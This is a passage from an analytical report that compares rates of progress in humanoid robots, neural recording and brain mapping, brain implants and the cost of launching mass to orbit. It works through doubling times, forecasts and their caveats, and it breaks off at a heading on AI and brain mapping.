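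The three research firms agree more closely on growth than on the total. Their figures imply a doubling time of five to six months. Denain and Rivière found a doubling time of six months for 2022–25, but they aren't confident that this trend will continue, because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which implies the doubling time lengthening to about 16 months.

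Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments by use supports the point about buyers. Entertainment took 33.6%, data collection and research 27%, and guiding visitors 19%. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots together in six months. Factories install about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same length of time.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, says that more than 70% of humanoids went to industrial and commercial uses. The two sources may not conflict, since Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding, manufacturing and logistics add up to 70%, and Smart Analytics Global may count entertainment and guiding as commercial uses.

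It is harder to say how many humanoids work without a human operator. IFR says that most current applications are specialised and often require teleoperation, but gives no percentage. People presumably steer some of the robots bought for data collection, since companies record demonstrations that way.

Price is probably a smaller obstacle than reliability, at least in homes. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000. Production can grow quickly when a robot is both cheap and useful, as it has for four-legged robots. Chinese makers sell them for inspection and security and have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with entry-level models at about $1,600. Production reached about 81,000 in 2025 and has been doubling every ten months, a trend that Rivière and Denain consider more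 reliable than the one for humanoids.

### What slows robots down

Robot companies have to create their own training data because there is no store of recorded movement comparable to the text that language models learned from. Figure trained the first version of its system on about 500 hours of people controlling robots remotely. Xiaomi used more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement for *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). That model beat earlier ones on RoboCasa365, a test in simulated kitchens, but succeeded only 57.4% of the time.

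Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026). The company reports that its robots' success at chores rose sixfold within a month. A success rate can rise sixfold only if it starts below 17%, so the reported gain also suggests that the robots performed poorly before.

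Testing robots is also slow. Nguyen and colleagues' tests took 41 days and up to 30 full-time operators, who had to reset the objects after each attempt. By contrast, a developer can rerun a coding benchmark overnight.

Unlike software, robots also wear out. IFR's count of robots in use rose 9%, or about 420,000, but factories installed 600,000. Roughly 180,000 older robots must therefore have dropped out of the count, so nearly a third of the new ones only made up for that loss.

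Safety is a bigger problem for robots that learn than for those that follow a script, because nobody can list a learning robot's movements in advance. Factories usually fence off conventional arms, and Vulcan works in an area closed to people, but a home robot can't have either protection. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, operators stopped one trained model for safety reasons after a single attempt at a task, and another after nine. IFR names safety standards as one of the main barriers to humanoids, along with training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case.

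Factory capacity would become the bottleneck if robots suddenly became much more useful. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new plant takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million of these a year, which limits output to 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry buys the reducers.

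That is about 30 times production in 2025, or five doublings. At the current pace, humanoid makers would reach the cap around the middle of 2028, though gear makers are already expanding. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. For now, the shortage of useful work that humanoids can do limits production, which is still far below the cap.

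### Is robot capability growing exponentially?

No robotics measure yet shows a sustained exponential trend in capability. Figure's package runs come closest, growing from one hour to 64 in about a year, or six doublings. But the length of a run depends partly on how long Figure chooses to keep going, and it doesn't measure the range of jobs a robot can do.

Success rates have the same defect as percentage scores for AI, since they stop at 100%. The failure rate might be a better unit because it can keep halving. Going from 95% reliability to 99.9% adds only 4.9 percentage points, but it cuts failures by a factor of 50, or between five and six halvings, and could decide whether a warehouse needs someone standing next to the robot. Researchers would have to repeat the same tasks in unfamiliar places for several years to show a trend. The results from Nguyen and colleagues could be the first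 point on such a curve if later testers rate difficulty the same way.

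## How fast is neuroscience advancing?

Unlike robotics, neuroscience has a measure of capability that has grown exponentially for decades: the number of neurons (nerve cells) that researchers can record at once. *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) surveyed 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that this number had doubled about every seven years. The cost of mapping the brain's wiring has fallen a little faster. Still too few people have brain implants to show a trend.

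### Electrodes and microscopes

Stevenson and Kording's best estimate was that the number of neurons recorded at once doubled every 7.4 years, growing just under 10% a year. They expected it to reach about 1,000 within 15 years. Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* finds that this forecast has largely held.

*Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the trend with newer data, but reanalyses have produced shorter doubling times. The neuroscience blog xcorr reports that Stevenson had lowered the estimate to six years. Its own analysis gave 4.5 years with a model that weights the largest recordings more heavily, and 3.6 years with one that lets progress speed up. Stevenson then tried slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in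 Neural Recording*, a running list of results, still gives about seven. These estimates rest on much the same recordings, so much of the spread comes from the choice of model.

These estimates also apply mainly to electrodes, which pick up the small voltage change when a neuron fires. A modern probe called Neuropixels has thousands of recording sites along a thin strip of silicon. Each site picks up several neurons at once, so software has to work out which signal came from which cell. Electrodes can time each firing to the millisecond, but they record a few thousand neurons at most.

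Optical imaging can record far more neurons. Researchers usually alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. xcorr estimates that the number of neurons recorded this way doubles in a little under two years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse, but the microscope captures only about two frames a second, too few to detect individual firings.

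Zanichelli and colleagues compare imaging with electrodes by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of readings per second, which they cap at 200. Imaging a million neurons twice a second yields two million readings a second. Recording 5,000 neurons with electrodes, at the capped rate of 200, yields one million. Imaging therefore captures 200 times as many neurons but only about twice as much data. By this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years.

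### How far off is a whole mouse brain?

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a million is slightly more than 1% of them. Going from 1% to 100% takes 6.6 doublings, since 2^6.6 is about 100. At six to seven years per doubling, that would take 40 to 46 years.

This estimate takes its starting point from imaging and its pace from electrodes. Keeping the methods apart gives very different answers:

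| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, 1% of neurons | 2 years (imaging) | 6.6 | 13 |
| Imaging, 1% of neurons | 6–7 years (electrodes) | 6.6 | 40–46 |
| Electrodes, 5,000 neurons | 3.6 years (electrodes, accelerating model) | 13.8 | 50 |
| Electrodes, 5,000 neurons | 6–7 years (electrodes) | 13.8 | 83–96 |

Urai and colleagues' own extrapolation, from 2021, was similarly wide, at between two decades and a century.

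The 13-year figure is probably too optimistic. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1–1.5 millimetres. The million-neuron recordings cover the upper surface of the cortex, but about 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that replacing the top of a mouse's skull with curved glass exposes only about 0.8 to 1.1 million neurons. The number of neurons that researchers can image in a mouse may therefore be close to levelling off.

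A new method could also make progress faster than estimated, as imaging did. Since 2008, electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons to several thousand, or about four doublings, while imaging has grown from a few thousand to a million, or about eight. A forecast based on electrodes alone would have been far too low. Possible successors include "neural dust" (tiny wireless sensors scattered through the brain) and chemicals that make living tissue transparent. Zanichelli and colleagues regard neural dust as speculative and think no other foreseeable technology could record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed. They think it will never be possible to record all 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

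Even in much smaller brains, researchers have not recorded every neuron. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva, which has around 100,000 neurons, and about half of the 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

### What a wiring map costs

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a brain and the connections between them. Researchers make one from a dead brain, so they avoid the limits of recording from a living animal.

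To trace the neurons in a brain, researchers first preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next. The fibres are thin, and one that runs for a millimetre can pass through 50,000 images. A mistake in any of them can send the trace into the wrong cell. Finally, people check the result for places where the software has cut one neuron in two or joined two together.

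Researchers took 15 years to produce the first connectome, of *C. elegans*, which they published in 1986. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for tracing the neurons, so they followed them across printed photographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the project cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

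The cost fell 165-fold in 39 years, halving about every 5.3 years. The number of neurons mapped per dollar grew by about 14% a year, which is above Azhar's 10% threshold and close to the long-run rate of improvement in solar panels. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different animals, and zebrafish neurons are easier to trace than mammalian ones.

Work on mammal brains shows why proofreading makes up most of the cost. Correcting the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In the best-known mouse dataset, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, people had fully proofread only about 1,700 of roughly 100,000 neurons by January 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $1 billion for proofreading an entire mouse brain. For 70 million neurons, $1 billion is about $14 each, which would be enough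 only if most neurons are much easier to proofread than the large cortical ones, or if the tools improve.

Brain-mapping tools are improving quickly. The developers of one AI system reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images. If similar gains hold up on other datasets, imaging could become the main expense. Estimates suggest that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes four or five years. Each microscope can cost $10 million to buy and about as much again to maintain, so the microscopes alone could cost $400 million to $1 billion.

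The size of finished maps gives another rough trend. It took 38 years to get from the worm's 300 neurons to a complete fruit fly brain of about 140,000, published in 2024, so the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and at the same pace a complete mouse map would be finished in the early 2060s. Current projects are aiming for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. Cheaper proofreading could bring the date forward a lot, since there is no physical barrier to going faster, but the microscopes would still need funding.

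Many of these researchers ultimately want to build a brain emulation, a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal processes. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect to emulate the brains of zebrafish larvae and fruit flies in three to eight years, and a human brain in a few decades. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, so this forecast is not independent.

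### Implants in people

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands for a device such as a computer cursor. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the American company Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant in people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device.

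Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants before its new trial, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company did not announce how many people the trial will include or how long it will last, and it still can't sell the implant.

Chinese groups have reached similar numbers:

- NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, was in 32 people by March 2026, according to Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026). China approved it for sale that month, before any other country had approved an implant of this kind. A Shanghai hospital carried out the first commercial operation on 13 July, as Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, reports.
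- Beinao-1, from the state-backed company NeuCyber, was in seven people in March, according to Reuters' *Beijing-backed brain chip firm says it is 3 years behind Musk's Neuralink* (2026). The total had reached 16 by June, according to Global Times' *China's Beinao No. 1 BCI system completes 16 implantations*, and more than 40 by late November, according to People's Daily's *「北脳1号」、人体への埋め込み手術40例以上を実施 麻痺患者の運動機能再建を支援* (2026).
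- StairMed, another Shanghai company, described three patients who control a computer with its implant in Global Times' *China's implantable BCI tech helps quadriplegic patients return to work*.

Together that makes a little over 100 people. Beinao-1's total doubled about every three months between March and November, while Neuralink's rose from 21 in January to just over 30. Growth rates mean little at this size, since developers decide in advance how many people to enrol. The Beinao-1 team, for example, had planned 36 operations for the year.

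The devices also differ in how deep they go. Neuralink's robot inserts flexible threads into the brain itself. Beinao-2, a newer NeuCyber device that was still in animal tests in March, also uses flexible threads that go into the brain. NeuCyber's chief executive told Reuters that Beinao-2 was about three years behind Neuralink. Beinao-1 and NEO rest on the brain's outer membrane, which makes the surgery less risky but gives a coarser signal.

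### Why understanding and treatment lag behind the data

In 2011, Stevenson and Kording tested how well different models could predict when a neuron would fire. Models that treat each neuron separately did not improve as more neurons were recorded, and models that include the influence of other neurons improved only with the logarithm of the number recorded. Each doubling of that number therefore adds the same amount of accuracy, and because the number doubles every six or seven years, accuracy grows only linearly over time. Musacchio points out that this applies to recordings that miss most of a neuron's inputs, and that accuracy should level off once recordings capture them.

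Extra neurons can also be redundant or irrelevant to the question. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment on monkeys in which a single summary of the activity predicted the animals' choices almost as well as the full dataset. In another experiment, only about 18% of neurons in the main visual area of mice responded to patterns shown on a screen. Fidgeting often affected brain activity more than the task did, even in well-trained animals.

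Urai and colleagues count these surprises as progress, since recordings of a few hand-picked neurons would have missed them. They argue that understanding closely follows the ability to measure. In the fruit fly, for example, recordings had already identified neurons that track which way the fly is facing. The connectome then showed how the connections between two cell types could convert directions relative to the fly's body into directions in the outside world.

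The worm is harder to reconcile with that view. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't fully reproduce its behaviour in a computer. One reason is that the diagram leaves out chemical signals that travel outside the connections. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons, signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. The best data-driven models can forecast the worm's neural activity for only about 20 seconds.

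Neuroscientists disagree about whether the main obstacle is a shortage of data or the difficulty of interpreting it. In the 2011 paper *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording argued that data alone can't explain how people think, and that interpretation would become the central problem. Zanichelli and colleagues say that models are still severely short of data. They cite an analysis suggesting that modeling even the worm *C. elegans* would take almost ten times as many recordings as exist today.

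These positions are closer than they sound, because the shortage is mostly of particular kinds of data. Very different settings of a model can produce the same activity, so passive recordings often can't show which settings are right. Researchers need to switch neurons on and off and watch what happens, and they need recordings and wiring maps from the same animal, which are extremely rare. Researchers also lack access to much of the existing data. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5% of it is public.

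Treatment depends even less on the number of neurons recorded. NEO, the first of these implants to be approved for sale, has only eight electrodes. They pick up activity when a patient imagines moving a hand, and a computer uses that signal to drive an air-powered glove (People's Daily, *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*). A surgeon involved in the trial said all 32 patients could grasp objects they couldn't before, though an outside researcher told Nature that this was still very few people. Recording single neurons does seem to help with finer control. StairMed says its patients can move a cursor about as well as people using their hands, and some now do paid work from a computer.

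The slow steps are mostly medical. NEO's developers relied on 18 months of safety data, and better electrodes would not have sped up that collection. In an early test, some of Neuralink's threads failed, which weakened the signal. Zhao Jizong, a Chinese neurosurgeon, told an academic meeting that the main bottleneck is now a shortage of staff trained to help patients use the devices after surgery. Beijing has begun training such staff.

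## How fast is access to space getting cheaper?

In *From Sputnik to Starship*, the economists Terzi and Nicoli (2026) estimate that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Their data cover 4,405 launches over that period.

That is a 22-fold fall in 65 years, or a halving about every 14 years. The mass that a dollar can lift has grown by about 5% a year, half of Azhar's 10% threshold. Terzi and Nicoli describe launch as improving faster than solar panels because they compare learning rates. Launch costs fall by 21.2% each time the total payload sent to orbit doubles, while solar prices fall by 20.2% each time solar output doubles. But solar output has doubled far more often, so between 1975 and 2023 solar prices fell by 99.8% and launch costs by 85%.

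### What counts as the cost

Terzi and Nicoli count what it costs to build a rocket that is ready to fly, including overheads and quality control but not research and development. This excludes the $3 billion that SpaceX spent on developing its Starship rocket in 2025. They divide the cost by the most the rocket could carry to low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground. Then they average over all launches, so rockets that fly more often have more influence on the result.

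Most earlier estimates priced rockets individually. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) put NASA's Space Shuttle at $54,500 per kilogram and SpaceX's Falcon 9 at $2,720. The Falcon 9 figure is the advertised price divided by the maximum payload. CSIS's *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit* also compares rockets individually. In *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (Choi, 2026), Nicoli objects that such figures ignore how much each rocket launched. The world average for 2025 is higher than Jones's figure for Falcon 9 partly because more expensive rockets still fly.

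Dividing by capacity rather than the mass actually launched also makes launches look cheaper than they are. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* gives about 4,900 tonnes launched in 2025, but this must be capacity, because the actual mass was much lower. Charting the Rubicon's *SpaceX S1 Chart Pack* puts SpaceX's deliveries that year at 2,213 tonnes. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, so the world total for 2025 was at most about 2,800 tonnes. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk says SpaceX could control nearly all orbital payloads by 2027* gives 744 tonnes for one quarter of 2025, a pace of about 3,000 tonnes a year.

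Rockets therefore carried a little under 60% of their nominal capacity, and each kilogram delivered cost roughly $6,400–6,900. Some of the unused capacity was probably never available, because Falcon 9 can lift about 23 tonnes only if SpaceX gives up the booster (the lower stage), which it normally lands and reuses. This affects the long-run trend only if rockets now fly fuller or emptier than they used to.

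### Two falls and a stall

Launch costs fell quickly during the race to the Moon, halving roughly every six years to about $20,000 per kilogram by the early 1970s. Then they rose slightly and stayed flat until the early 1990s. They have since halved every 14 years on average, though Terzi and Nicoli find that learning sped up around 2010, when Falcon 9 first flew.

The end of the Apollo programme helps explain the stall. By 1969 very heavy rockets could carry payloads to orbit for $5,200 per kilogram in 2015 dollars, according to *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* (2021). When NASA retired Saturn V, the largest of them, one of the cheapest rockets dropped out of the average.

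In the early 1970s, most experts thought launches would cost $2,200 per kilogram within a few years, and forecasts for the 1980s went as low as $400–600. The US Shuttle instead cost $54,500 per kilogram, by Jones's figure. NASA reused the orbiter but had to refurbish it extensively between flights, so reusing a spacecraft doesn't guarantee a cheap launch.

*Feasibility Study* dates the end of the stall to about 2010, not the early 1990s, with an average of $18,500 per kilogram until then. The difference may arise because Terzi and Nicoli weight their average by use, so it falls whenever customers move to cheaper rockets, even if no rocket gets cheaper.

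### Learning or switching?

Terzi and Nicoli find that the cost of access to space fell by about 17% per doubling of cumulative payload during the Cold War and 44% afterwards. They take this as early evidence that commercial launch and international cooperation cut costs better than state rivalry did. But the fastest yearly fall on record came in the 1960s, despite the low rate per doubling, because cumulative payload started near zero and doubled quickly.

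Most of the 44% comes from payload moving to cheaper rockets, rather than from learning in the ordinary sense. Within a single family of rockets, cost has fallen by only about 8% per doubling since the Cold War. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the average fell only because of the move to cheaper rockets. Since 1995, costs within families have fallen too, but the move to cheaper rockets has lowered the average more.

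Switching payload to a cheaper rocket can lower the average launch cost only until all of it has moved. Terzi and Nicoli put SpaceX's share of world payload at roughly 75%, so moving the rest to Falcon 9 would lower the average much less than the switch so far has. Another large fall probably requires a cheaper rocket. The average could also rise without any rocket becoming more expensive. The space journalist Leonard David reports, from a companion paper, that American launches cost less than a third as much as European ones, so the average would rise if European governments moved satellites to European rockets to avoid depending on SpaceX.

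### Checking the forecast

Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast is that launch costs will be $1,569 per kilogram in 2030 and $273 in 2040. At the headline rate, costs fall 21.2% each time cumulative payload doubles, and reaching the 2030 figure would take 3.8 doublings. At a rate of 44%, it would take 1.6. They forecast about one doubling by then.

If payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average for 2010–25, yearly capacity will rise from 4,900 tonnes in 2025 to 9,100 in 2030, for a total of about 36,000 tonnes over those five years. Cambridge gives growth rates of 4% a year for 2000–19 and 31% since 2020, which imply that about 30,000 tonnes were launched from 2000 to 2025. Another 36,000 tonnes would double that cumulative total 1.1 times, or fewer if launches before 2000 are included.

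The forecast gets to $1,569 because Terzi and Nicoli use a faster learning rate, estimated from the years since 2010. If cumulative payload grows by 13.3% a year, it doubles 0.9 times by 2030 and 2.7 times by 2040, and their published costs then imply a fall of about 62% per doubling:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed for $1,569 | Cost in 2030 | Cost in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.2% (whole period) | 3.8 | $3,100 | $2,000 |
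| 44% (since the Cold War) | 1.6 | $2,300 | $800 |
| About 62% (implied by the forecast) | 0.9 | $1,600 | $280 |

So at the rate in the headlines, the cost in 2040 would be about seven times the forecast. The 62% comes from 15 years in which one company's rocket took over most of the market, and using it means assuming that something similar will happen again.

Terzi and Nicoli nevertheless consider their forecast conservative. When they fitted the model to data up to 2015, it tended to underestimate the fall over the next ten years. Payload has also grown much faster than 13.3% recently. If it kept growing by 31% a year, the world would add about 59,000 tonnes by 2030. That would be at most 1.6 doublings, just enough to reach $1,569 at the 44% rate.

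The 2026 figures fit steady exponential growth poorly. SpaceX's mass to orbit rose from 1,210 tonnes in 2023 to 1,700 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025. In the first three quarters of 2026 it was 1,517 tonnes, on 113 launches, according to *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет* (2026). That pace would give about 2,020 tonnes for the year, 9% less than in 2025, though this could be a pause before Starship takes over.

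Growth in launched mass also depends heavily on one customer, SpaceX itself. Only 312 of the 2,213 tonnes it launched in 2025 were for outside customers, and most of the rest was satellites for Starlink, its internet service. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) describes prices of $200 per kilogram or less as plausible by the mid-2030s, but says launched mass is unlikely to keep growing fast enough for that without large satellite networks from other companies. The paper proposes such a network, for data centres in orbit, so its projection isn't disinterested.

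### Cost and price

Falling costs help customers only if launch companies pass on the savings. NASA's experience suggests that they often don't. In *Counting Stars and Costs*, Kim (2024) examined what the agency pays rather than advertised prices. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* describes the version published in 2025, which covers 88 uncrewed missions from 1996 to 2024. After inflation, NASA's launch costs per kilogram rose 2.82% a year, enough to more than double over the period. A new provider entered the market in 2016, but Kim found no significant change in the trend afterwards.

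NASA paid $152,000 per kilogram on average, about 40 times Terzi and Nicoli's figure for 2025. Most of that gap is weak evidence about profits, because Kim divides spending by the actual mass launched and includes extra services such as integration and support equipment, and the missions had varied destinations. Differences between missions are less likely to explain the upward trend, because Kim's models allow for them. NASA's own overheads don't explain it either, since payments to the launch companies alone rose even faster, by 4% a year.

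Kim suggests that the companies may have faced higher costs or kept the savings. Only four American companies were actively selling launches in 2024, and NASA can't easily postpone a mission when prices are high. Routine cargo flights to the International Space Station, which carry standard loads, did get cheaper, by 1.9% a year from 2012 to 2022. This suggests that standardisation matters as well as competition.

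Falcon 9 has a similar gap between cost and list price. Jones gave the list price as $62 million in 2018. Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites* (2026) gives $67 million for 2022 and $74 million for 2026, so the price has barely changed after inflation. The same article puts SpaceX's own cost at about $15 million a flight. If that rough figure is right, SpaceX keeps about four-fifths of the list price.

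Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, told investors on the company's August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026) that it launches competing satellite networks at the same fair price it charges everyone. That price can still be far above SpaceX's costs, and Starlink doesn't have to pay the margin. SpaceX made 122 of its 165 launches in 2025 for itself, most of them for Starlink. The public has probably gained more from cheap launches through satellite internet than through lower prices for launch customers.

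### How far Starship has got

Starship is the most likely to bring the next large fall in launch costs. Falcon 9 loses its upper stage on every flight, whereas SpaceX wants to reuse both of Starship's stages and carry 100 tonnes per flight. Terzi and Nicoli cite an estimate of about $1,000 per kilogram at the start of service, assuming full reuse, and possibly less than $500 within a few years. SpaceX aims to cut the cost by at least 99% from the historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less.

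By early December 2026 SpaceX had completed about half of the steps that full reuse requires:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Catch a booster at the launch tower | First done in October 2024; three caught so far, all version 1 |
| Fly a caught booster again | First done in May 2025; two reflown |
| Reach orbit and release working satellites | Done on 28 September 2026 |
| Catch an upper stage after it returns from orbit | Done on 14 November 2026 |
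| Catch a booster of the current version, V3 | Not yet |
| Recover both stages from one flight | Not yet |
| Fly a caught upper stage again | Not yet |
| Reuse the heat shield with little or no repair | Not yet |

In November SpaceX tried to recover both stages of Starship. The upper stage orbited the Earth 14 times and landed in the launch tower's mechanical arms, but the booster's engines stopped early after a low-propellant signal. Its guidance system steered it out over the Gulf of Mexico, where its safety system destroyed it. The dates and booster counts are from The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026) and *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*.

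TuttoTech's *Starship Flight 16 potrebbe arrivare il 16 dicembre* (2026) reports that Starship's next flight could launch as early as 16 December, though SpaceX hasn't confirmed the date and it may slip into 2027. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) reports that SpaceX hasn't yet demonstrated that it can refuel Starship in orbit, which missions to the Moon will require.

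The $1,000 estimate assumes all of the missing steps, of which the heat shield may matter most. Ya Libnan's *SpaceX Starship returns to landing pad from orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX is still designing tiles that need little or no refurbishment, and slow, expensive refurbishment was also the Shuttle's problem. Until SpaceX has flown the same upper stage several times, there is no good evidence of what reuse will cost.

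Starship also has to fly full to keep the cost per tonne low. The Aerospace Corporation (2026) compares very large rockets to cargo ships, which are cheap per tonne when full, and warns that making rockets larger eventually brings diminishing returns. Starship carried 26 of the newest Starlink satellites on each of its two orbital flights, but SpaceX expects it to carry up to 60. If a launch costs the same regardless of load, each satellite on those flights cost 2.3 times as much to launch as it would on a full rocket.

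## How do the four rates compare, and do they feed each other?

We can compare AI, robotics, neuroscience and space launch by how far each would advance while a law, a work practice or a skill caught up with it. If adaptation takes a fixed time L and a measure of a field's progress doubles every d, that measure grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over L. The table sets L at four years, much shorter than the half-century lag Ogburn described for workers' compensation.

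| Measure | Doubling or halving time | Change in four years |
|---|---|---|
| AI 50% time horizon | 3.6 months | about 10,000 times longer |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | 7 years | 1.5 times as many |
| Industrial robots in use | 8 years (9% a year) | 1.4 times as many |
| Launch cost per kilogram | 14 years | about 17% lower |

The AI row uses the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, and the launch row uses the average fall from 1960 to 2025 in Terzi and Nicoli's data.

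These rows measure different things, and none measures social effect. Time horizons and neuron counts are capabilities, the number of robots in use is adoption, and the last row is a cost. A 10,000-fold longer time horizon would change little if firms didn't use the models, whereas 1.4 times as many robots means about two million more machines working in factories.

The AI figure is also the least certain. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, a modest error can change the result greatly. With the 196-day doubling time that METR found for the whole period since 2019, the four-year factor is about 175 instead of 10,000. For recorded neurons, cutting the doubling time from seven years to 4.5 raises the factor only from 1.5 to 1.9. Taken literally, a 10,000-fold increase would turn a 16-hour horizon into 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. METR couldn't time anyone on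 such a task, so the measure would become unusable long before then, even if AI kept improving.

The choice of measure within a field can matter as much. Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. If that continued for four years, production would grow 256-fold, more than AI's slower trend, and reach about four million humanoids a year by 2029. The present supply of gears allows only an eighth of that.

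### Fast rates are concentrated in computing

AI's rate of improvement is unusual among technologies, while the rates of the other three fields are closer to the norm. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) estimate that 1,757 technologies improve by an average of 19% a year. A few very fast ones pull that average up, and more than 60% improve by less than 12.5% a year, so the typical rate is not far from Azhar's 10% threshold.

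Few technologies have decades of performance data, so Singh and colleagues worked from 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They grouped patents that shared a class in both the American and international classification systems, and kept every group of at least 100. They calculated how central each group's patents are in the citation network, meaning how often a patent lies on a path connecting other patents. Earlier work on 30 technologies with measured improvement rates had found a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the rate. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to predict the rates of all the other technologies.

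Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster than computer chips, which improve by an estimated 36.5% a year. These 201 include 106 of the 174 computing and communications technologies, or about 61%, compared with about 6% of all other technologies. The 20 fastest all involve software, and managing client-server networks comes first at 229% a year. The slowest include candles, at 2.8%, and mechanical hair removal, at 1.9%.

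The estimates for software deserve the most caution. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so there is little to check a figure like 229% against, and it isn't obvious what unit such measurements would use. The patent data also end in 2015, before the current generation of AI, and the cut-off of 100 patents may have removed some young technologies. The broad pattern is more credible, because the distribution of rates resembles the one other researchers found in direct cost data for about 53 technologies.

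Singh and colleagues think modularity explains much of the pattern. Programmers can usually rewrite one part of a well-designed program without touching the rest. In a machine, a heavier motor may need a stronger frame and a bigger battery, so improving one part can force changes to others. This matters for robots, which combine quickly improving software with slowly improving parts. Singh and colleagues estimate that electric motors improve by 8.8% a year and batteries and fuel cells by 13.3%, which correspond to doubling times of roughly eight and five years.

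### The case for convergence

If AI could speed up the slower fields, their past rates would be a poor guide to their future rates. The best-known version of this idea is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), a report that the engineer Mihail Roco and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge edited with sponsorship from the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging, because living and non-living matter share the same building blocks at the nanoscale and scientists were learning to work at that scale. Its four fields did not include robotics or spaceflight.

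Patent data offer some support for the idea that advances in one field feed advances in others. Technologies with central patents, which draw on and feed many other inventions, tend to improve faster. The number of patents in a field, a rough proxy for research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. Singh and colleagues conclude that ideas from outside a field matter more than the effort within it.

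That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The 1,757 estimated rates were calculated from centrality, so they can't show that central technologies improve faster. Only the 30 technologies with measured rates can, and even among those, fast improvement might be what makes a technology central, since inventors have good reason to build on and cite whatever is improving fastest.

People can also easily mistake a large one-off gain for a faster rate of progress. If AI makes one laboratory task 80 times cheaper, the laboratory gets the equivalent of more than six doublings at once, but its progress afterwards might continue at the old pace. The four trends accelerate each other only if the gains keep coming.

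### What AI does for brain mapping

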